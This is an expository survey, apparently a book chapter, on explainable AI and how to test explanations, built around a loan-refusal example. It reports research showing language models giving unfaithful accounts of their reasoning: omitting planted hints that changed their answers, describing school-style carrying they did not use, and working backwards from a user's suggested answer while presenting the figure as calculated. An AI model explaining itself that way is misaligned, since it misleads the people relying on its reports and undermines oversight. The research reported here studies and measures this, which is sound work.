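A method can give a correct explanation without examining the model. Suppose the lender's software writes "missed payments" on every refusal where the applicant's file shows any. The refused applicant's letter would be correct. But suppose we replace the formula with 20 + income − 5 × debt, which doesn't include missed payments. The applicant scores 20 + 40 − 50 = 10, and the lender refuses again. The software would still write "missed payments", which would now be wrong, because it checks only the file and not the model.

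Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They ran two tests:

- They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change substantially.
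- They shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network, which memorised the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Simple gradient maps, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network's layers. Some methods gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although many of their underlying values had changed sign.

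Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird will easily believe that the classifier relied on the bird, so a convincing picture is weak evidence about the model.

#### What followed

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later made the tests look less decisive by showing that their results depended on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that one. Guided BackProp passed this modified check.

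Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of random noise score very well on tests that randomise the network's weights, because two noisy pictures rarely resemble each other. When they instead covered up parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, they found that Guided BackProp clearly beat the gradient methods, reversing the earlier ranking.

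Some researchers argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers still ignore whatever they ignored before, such as the flat surface of a lake, so the map should still show the lake as unimportant. In one common type of network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained noticeably correlated.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems slightly too strong after these results, because a failure is a good reason to investigate a method, but the cause may be the task or the way the researchers randomised the network. The 2018 paper still established that researchers should compare an explanation method with something that can't be explaining the model.

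*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break another network's internal activity into features, to language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models.

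In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead, fixing part of it at random values or keeping that part close to them. The best of these partly randomised versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and its features worked about as well for editing the model's outputs. In a separate experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known features, all four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%. A tool can therefore reproduce a network's activity quite well and still divide it into the wrong parts.

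### When a language model explains itself

Language models can also produce explanations in words. Suppose the lender gives the application to a language model and asks for a decision with a reason. The model might write, "I recommend refusal because the applicant missed two payments." This reads like a loan officer's explanation, but nobody has used an explanation method to examine the model. The model generated the sentence in much the same way as it generates any other text, and it may or may not match what produced the recommendation.

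Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared such an account with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. They traced the answer to two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as roughly 92. The other found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

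When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The trace for this longer conversation showed the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those that people wrote in its training data, while training on correct answers shaped the method it uses.

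The account is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. It also describes a correct way to add 36 and 59 to get 95. Finding the false part required looking inside the model. A prediction test on sums that the model gets right would not catch it, because the method described and the method the model used give the same answers.

The trace can also be unfaithful to the model, because Lindsey and colleagues traced an approximation of Claude built from parts that are easier to interpret. They say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They tested what they found by intervening on the real model. For example, the model uses the same "6 plus 9" feature to complete a reference to volume 36 of a journal in which the year is the volume number plus 1959. When they swapped that feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995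 to 1998. So the feature does affect the real model's prediction, though the trace may have missed other parts of the computation.

#### Planted hints

Tracing is slow, and outsiders can't do it on models whose weights are secret. A quicker test is to plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it. Anthropic used this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Young (2026) summarises the design and results in *Lie to Me*. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a model with published weights.

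Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. This rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models.

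DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. Young's main judge was a language model used to decide whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. When Young instead searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges, the overall figure rose from 70% to 83%, and one model's rose from 68% to 99%. We learn little from a single percentage from a hint test unless we also know what counted as acknowledging the hint.

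The person who asked may also never see the chain of thought. In a rougher analysis based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A customer who received only the final answer would therefore usually miss a hint that an auditor could find in the chain of thought.

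Planted hints are artificial, but there is other evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases where models gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. Lindsey and colleagues also traced Claude's computation when a user gave it a hard calculation and suggested an answer. Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate figure that would lead to it, then wrote that figure down as though it had calculated it.

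#### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

Mayne and colleagues think hint tests will become less useful as hints stop swaying models' answers. They applied the prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted the original model's answer for a similar patient or employee, with and without the explanation.

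Explanations from all 18 models reduced prediction errors, by 11% to 37% depending on the model. The reduction was largest for questions about diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

Any sensible explanation might help a little by supplying context. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. This suggests that models have some access to their own reasons that other models lack. But most of the gain survived the swap, so any capable model could have supplied much of what an explanation conveys.

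In 6–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle can't have been the whole reason for its first choice.

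Such cases need not involve concealment. In the questions about people's incomes, explanations were misleading more often when education or occupation changed than when race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing their use of relevant factors.

Two other studies tested explanations by changing what they cited. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether the prediction changed. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. But bigger models don't do better on every test. Young found almost no relationship with size, and Mayne and colleagues found a relationship in some model families but not among the leading commercial models.

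In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose between several options with short profiles, then name something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the other two, the difference was not significant.

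Rastogi got the clearest result by adding an irrelevant sentence to an option. In the experiment with six options, this affected the model's choice more when the option was one criticized in the model's explanation than when it was one the explanation hadn't mentioned. Without this control, a tester would have credited some explanations with an effect that any edit in that place could produce. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs. A changed answer may therefore be due to chance. Rastogi guarded against this by having the models always output the most likely next word. All 1,264 repeats without an edit then gave the original choice.

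#### Training models to describe themselves

If models learn to explain by imitating people, perhaps different training could teach them to report what they do. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this on two small models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. The researchers inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report" changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive from wanting to help to wanting the credit. The training rewarded explanations for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the answer and for omitting it when it hadn't.

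The correlation between influence and mention was close to zero before training and reached 0.66 afterwards, or 0.69 on a set of questions the models had not trained on. Cheah and colleagues also tried teaching the models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The models learned to do that but still did not mention the influential words in their explanations, which suggests that recognising an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

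Training models to disclose the influence of inserted words carried over to phrases expressing the user's opinion in only one of the two models, and only weakly. Training on opinions did not carry over to inserted words. A lender therefore could not assume that a model trained to disclose one kind of influence would disclose others.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models to describe their internal features, the causal structure of their activity and the influence of particular words. The models could then answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model generally learned to explain itself better than even a much more capable model learned to explain it, which agrees with what Mayne and colleagues found.

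These models learned from the results of existing interpretability techniques. If a technique is wrong about a network, training on its results teaches the network to repeat the error fluently. The random baselines for sparse autoencoders show that some techniques can look much better than they are. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly acknowledges that truly faithful explanations are unavailable as training examples. Its models learned instead from constructed explanations that merely scored better on tests of faithfulness.

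### Leaving out a cause and citing a false one

Everyday explanations are partial by design, so leaving something out is not in itself a fault. Cheah and colleagues sort explanations by whether a factor influenced the output and whether the explanation mentions it. This gives four cases, which also apply to a refusal letter.

| | The letter cites the factor | The letter leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
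| Changing the factor could have changed the decision | True: the missed payments | Partial: the income of 40 |
| Changing the factor would have made no difference | False: the applicant's postcode | Rightly omitted: the postcode |

Their training reward penalizes an omission and a false citation equally. That suits an experiment in which a single inserted word reversed the answer, but it would be too strict about omissions in a refusal letter. An applicant who is told about the payment record can dispute it even if the letter doesn't mention income. But an applicant who is wrongly told that the postcode was the reason may move house unnecessarily, and won't think to check the payment record. American law similarly requires only the principal reasons, but they must be accurate.

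Hint tests, by contrast, count only omissions, so a model that listed every word of the question as a reason would get a perfect score. Leaving out the hint is more serious than giving a partial explanation, as people do all the time, because the hint was the only difference between the run in which the model chose one answer and the run in which it chose another. An explanation of why the model chose this answer rather than that one therefore needs to mention the hint. The other reasons in the explanation may have played some part, but they were present in both runs and can't account for the switch.

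An omission can also make the rest of an explanation false, as it would if the lender's letter gave the necessary income without the words "with the same debt". When Claude worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, it left out the suggestion and also presented a figure as the result of a calculation it had not done.

How accurate an explanation must be depends on what it claims. If an analyst's approximation put the necessary income at 58 instead of 60, the error would be small, but an applicant who relied on it would score 20 + 58 − 30 = 48 and be refused again. The same approximation could still support the vaguer claim that a higher income would have helped. When a letter gives a target figure, the lender should get it from the model itself.

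High average fidelity is not enough, because a lender could still send some applicants a letter with a false reason. With an ordinary scoring model, software can easily check each letter by changing the factor it cites and rerunning the model, then hold back any letter whose claim fails. With a language model, the lender would have to repeat the test several times because the answer may vary, and passing would still not show how the model reached its decision.

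Many applicants don't need that last piece of knowledge. A letter that listed deductions of 10 points for the debt and 20 for the missed payments would misdescribe the formula's steps, much as Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 misdescribed its addition. But the total would be right, and the applicant could correctly infer that they would regain the 20 points if they had no missed payments. A developer looking for the line of code that subtracts 20, however, would not find one.

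## Check that the person who asked now understands

Suppose a refused applicant reads in the lender's letter that a clean payment record would have led to approval. The applicant proves that one of the two missed payments was recorded by mistake and applies again. The lender refuses again because the other missed payment still keeps the score below 50. The lender never wrote that correcting one entry would be enough, but some readers will assume it. To find out how many, the lender has to test the letter on people.

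Researchers rarely run such tests. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned evaluation by people in their titles or abstracts, and only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on anyone. The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included phrases like "user evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for such tests. They cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers that put the share at one in five.

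The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Some asked participants only whether they thought the method was explainable, and others compared it with an obviously bad explanation.

### Ways to measure understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers set tasks that would be hard without it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new case, such as a stranger's loan application. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case and its output, then predicts the output after someone changes the case. The refused applicant mostly needs to be able to make the second kind of prediction.

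Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how one model would classify film reviews and whether another would classify people as earning over $50,000, first without explanations and then with them. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point. Showing students the most similar example the model had learned produced the other clear gain, 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation.

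More recently, *Transferable XAI* (2026) found that people who received explanations estimated an AI's output more accurately than people who received none.

People can also predict well without knowing the model's rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted roughly where to look. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

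When the highlighting was fully correct, participants averaged 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty-three of these 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 right, but only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. A lender should still ask people to give the reason as well as the prediction.

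#### Spotting errors

An explanation can help people predict a model's output but make them worse at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Only some participants saw the model's formula, and the model used either two features or eight. All participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices.

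People who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because its formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note that drew attention to the odd apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. They think people overlooked the strange layout because the formula had overloaded them with information.

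#### Contesting a decision or acting on it

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish contestability from recourse and define it as giving people enough information on which to base a demand that a decision be revoked. People may need little understanding of the model to contest a decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), where experts judged explanations under the GDPR, one participant said of SHAP charts that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".

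*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared how able people felt to act on a decision after an explanation with how able they were in a test. Shapley explanations made people feel able to act but did not significantly help them do so, because people didn't know what other values the features could take. Counterfactual explanations did help people act, but made them significantly worse at generalising to other cases, perhaps by focusing attention on the few things a person could change.

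The right task depends on who asked. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to choose the most accurate of three models after seeing explanations of them. That task would suit somebody buying a scoring model, but an applicant doesn't choose between models.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is the easiest measure, but their answers often have little to do with how they perform. Baer and colleagues gave some participants heatmaps that overlapped the important stretch by only 70% or 55%. These groups predicted barely better than chance, at 54% and 53%, yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct heatmaps. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly.

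*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports studies with 40 and 107 people who used an interface based on SHAP. Participants' sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in detail until they have to show it.

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent people from misunderstanding explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

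Even an empty explanation can reassure people. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but conveys nothing, as in "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), one study found that such explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did, and another found that they could cause misplaced trust. The paper also describes an earlier chess puzzle experiment by the same researchers, in which people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebic ones. A performance test can therefore expose an empty explanation that a satisfaction survey would miss.

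### Explanations written by language models

Language models easily produce fluent explanations, which makes it more important to check whether an explanation informs people or only reassures them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without an explanatory text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people with the least experience of such charts. But the study measured only what participants thought they understood, so the text may have made the charts clearer or merely made people more comfortable with them.

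In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, once before reading GPT-4's explanation and once after. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Even that small gain might be partly due to participants trying the same questions a second time.

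Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. In one example, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous, but that detail did not determine its answer.

Hong and Roth also gave language models the prediction task, with a wider set of explanations. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both had answered. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models that stand in for people can bypass the explanation. Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors and found that models' explanations of themselves reduced prediction errors. This shows that the explanations contained useful information, but not that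 a person could have used it.

#### Persuasion and information

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, which most of the participants couldn't solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

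| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so they seem to have informed people somewhat. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both, but more for right answers. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. However, each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of up to about 14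 points could be chance.

More troubling, participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how the first model reached its answer.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive AI systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

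### A test for the refused applicant

The lender can test its letter on volunteers who resemble its customers and imagine that they have applied for the loan. It shouldn't use real applicants, because the control group gets no reasons and real applicants are entitled to them. Every volunteer sees the same file, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments, and learns that the lender refused the loan. The lender then assigns them at random to three groups:

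- a control group that receives no explanation;
- a group that receives a placebic letter of the same length as the real one;
- a group that receives the real letter.

The real letter says that the applicant would have been approved if they had missed no payments, or if they had an income of 60 with the same debt and payment record. All three groups then answer questions like these.

| Question | Correct answer | What it measures |
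|---|---|---|
| Would the lender approve someone with an income of 70, a debt of 10 and two missed payments? | Yes, with a score of 60 | Predicting an output |
| Would it have approved you with an income of 55 and nothing else changed? | No, the score would be 45 | Predicting the effect of a change |
| Would it have approved you with one missed payment? | No, the score would be 40 | Noticing what the letter leaves open |
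| The lender refused someone with an income of 60, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. Was that a mistake? | Yes, the score should be 70 | Spotting an error |
| Your bank statements show that you made both payments. What would you tell the lender? | The payment record is wrong | Contesting the decision |
| The record is right. Should you raise your income to 60 or halve your debt? | Raise your income, because halving the debt gives only 45 | Acting on the decision |
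| How well do you understand why the lender refused you? | None | Felt understanding |

No question should repeat a sentence from the letter. Asking "Would a clean record have led to approval?" would only test whether people had read it. The full test needs several questions of each kind, with as many approvals as refusals, so that people can't do well by always answering "refuse". It should also include surprising decisions, so that volunteers can't succeed by guessing what a sensible lender would do. For example, the lender would refuse someone with an income of 90, a debt of 25 and two missed payments, who scores 20 + 90 − 75 = 35.

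The question about one missed payment is there because the letter doesn't answer it. Volunteers should have to choose yes or no, then say whether they got that answer from the letter. If many in the real-letter group choose yes and say they got it from the letter, the lender should add "One missed payment would still have led to a refusal." *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a similar mistake. A refused applicant sets out to follow a counterfactual explanation and assumes it will still hold when she is two years older, although the model may treat her differently by then.

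Suppose the control group answers 60% of the questions correctly and the real-letter group 75%, so the letter's effect is 15 percentage points. If the placebic group also scores 60% but feels it understands as well as the real-letter group does, the lender has learned not to rely on satisfaction ratings. Both before and after the other questions, the lender should ask people how well they feel they understand, because trying to answer may lower their confidence.

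The groups must be large enough. Baer and colleagues calculated that about 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so a lender looking for a difference of about 4 points would need roughly 200 per group.

### If the letter makes no difference

If the real-letter group does no better than the control group, the lender has to check whether the test could have detected a useful effect before looking for a cause. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a difference under 10 percentage points, or two questions out of 20, would be too small to matter. When they reduced the heatmap's overlap from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 2 points and they could rule out a drop of 10 or more, which is evidence that the change made no meaningful difference. When they reduced it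 from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 7 points, but the data were compatible with both no drop and a drop of 15, so they couldn't tell whether the change mattered.

If the test was large enough, the explanation method may be the problem. The lender can give another group an answer worked out directly from the formula and see whether they do better. In the heatmap experiment, the highlighting was correct by design for one group, so a better method would not have helped the many members who still did little better than guessing. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured regions when asked what pattern the AI used, which suggests that some hadn't realised they needed to look at the curve underneath.

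That is a problem of presentation, and a letter can have the same problem if its wording hides the important fact. The lender can then rewrite the letter without changing its content and test it again. The note about odd apartments made a large difference even though the model and its formula stayed the same. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people had more trouble understanding SHAP explanations of cases close to the model's decision boundary, so applicants who only just miss the threshold may need a clearer letter than those who miss it by a lot.

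An explanation can also help some readers and not others. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested human-resources managers on a system that recommends job candidates. Showing which features influenced a candidate's score improved understanding only among managers who knew a lot about AI. Managers at every level of AI knowledge did worse when given detailed information about the model's criteria. An average over all managers would have hidden the benefit to those who knew a lot about AI, so a lender should decide before the test which groups of readers it will compare.

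The questions may be too easy or too hard. In the experiment by Hong and Roth, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer to one type of question 82% of the time before reading any explanation, which left little room for improvement. To check whether the questions are too hard, the lender can give a fourth group the formula, a worked example and a calculator. If even that group does no better than the control group, the questions are probably too hard.

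The questions may also measure something the applicant doesn't need. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which studied loan decisions, found that people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. The 2021 comparison with Shapley values found that counterfactuals helped people act but not generalise. The lender's letter may still be right for the refused applicant if it helps volunteers find the error in their own file, even if it doesn't help them predict what happens to strangers.

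## Other definitions of interpretability, and arguments against making it a goal

The lender's test uses Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition of interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand a model or one of its decisions. Other researchers define the word differently, and some think interpretability is the wrong goal. These disputes matter to the lender only if they would change how it builds its model or what it tells the refused applicant.

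### Interpretation as simplifying an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something a person does: taking an explanation that is hard to understand and deriving an easier one from it. This fits their claim that complexity makes a decision harder to understand but never makes it unexplainable.

Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the old one. An approximative interpretation gives roughly the same results in a simpler way, as LIME's linear formula does near a single case. A local interpretation covers fewer cases. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −1 and 1 become 1. If we only need to explain what it does with positive numbers, we can say that the output equals the input, which is simpler and still exactly right.

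The lender can treat the refusal in the same way. The full explanation is the formula, the threshold and the applicant's figures. For people with a debt of 10 and two missed payments, the formula reduces to income − 10, so they need an income of 60 to reach 50 points, and the lender can tell them that in a letter. A search for counterfactuals would produce the same figure, but a lender that derives it from the formula also knows exactly which applicants it applies to.

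In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) find this definition rather stipulative. Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable want to understand the network, and they don't usually start with an explanation they want to simplify. Erasmus and colleagues can answer that "interpreting a network" is shorthand for interpreting an explanation that involves it. This answer works for a lender that has its network's weights, since the weights and the applicant's figures make up a full explanation, however unreadable. But a lender that bought its model, and can only send it applications and read off scores, has no full explanation to start from, even though it can still find a counterfactual and write a useful letter.

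### Interpretation as what a result means to the user

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a different distinction between explanation and interpretation. It defines an explanation as an account of the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that its software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

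In one of his examples, which is similar to the loan example, an algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant for a rental home. The explanation gives the model's coefficients, puts in the applicant's data and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, so they should establish one.

Broniatowski bases the distinction on a psychological theory that people take in information at several levels of detail at once and prefer to base decisions on the vaguest level that still makes a useful distinction. He calls these vague versions gists. For example, if a classifier sorts cases into two equally common classes and is right 52.4% of the time, the gist is that it has no accuracy. One that is right 26.7% of the time looks worse, but an expert will see that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3%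 of the time. A gist can therefore give more insight than the exact figure if the reader has the background to form it.

For the refused applicant, the explanation in this sense is 20 + 40 − 10 × 3 = 30. The interpretation might be "You have missed payments while still in debt, which makes us doubt that you would repay us." This interpretation is close to what Mittelstadt and colleagues call an everyday explanation, so they and Broniatowski use the terms in nearly opposite ways. Broniatowski's own examples also blur the distinction. He counts "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as an explanation when a person says it, although it gives the applicant the same kind of information as the interpretation.

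The letter would change because his definition requires an interpretation to make sense in light of the system's purpose, and a loan model's purpose is to find people who will repay. The lender would therefore have to explain why missed payments are relevant to repayment, which takes evidence about borrowers. It would also have to check the gist against the model. The lender would have approved the applicant with the same debt and a clean record, so "You owe too much" would be the wrong gist, even though it is easy to take from the applicant's file.

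### Transparency and explanation after the fact

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that people use "interpretability" for several different things. (He is not the philosopher Peter Lipton, who wrote about contrastive explanation.) His main division is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and explanations produced after training, which can be useful without revealing how it works. He finds three kinds of transparency:

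- A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone comfortable with arithmetic can do this with the loan formula.
- A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. The loan formula would lose this property if the lender replaced income with "factor 7", a number bought from a data broker.
- A model has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example if they can prove that it will arrive at a single solution. The applicant can't tell this from the formula.

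The version with factor 7 shows why the division is useful. The applicant could still do the sum and confirm that the score was 30, but a letter with the line "You needed a factor 7 of 60" would give them nothing to dispute or improve.

Lipton also rejects the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs. Even the meaning of one weight can depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

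Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense, and that explanations given after the fact need a stated objective and evidence that they meet it. The lender would therefore have to replace "Our model is interpretable" with something a regulator could check, such as "Most volunteers who read our letter could tell which entry to dispute."

### Models that need no explanation method

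In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read directly. She thinks no single definition of interpretability can suit every field, but an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

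Her first argument against explaining black boxes is that a simplified copy that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and any other copy is sometimes wrong. If a copy is right for 90% of people, someone reading its explanation can't tell whether they are in the other 10%.

A copy can also match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has seen. A copy could therefore predict the software's outputs fairly well from a person's race, even if the software never used race.

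Her alternative is to search for a simple model from the start. One version of the search looks for the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

where size(f) might be the number of rules in f. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. An algorithm called CORELS used this approach on records from Broward County, Florida, and produced three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. Their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors. Long forms also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

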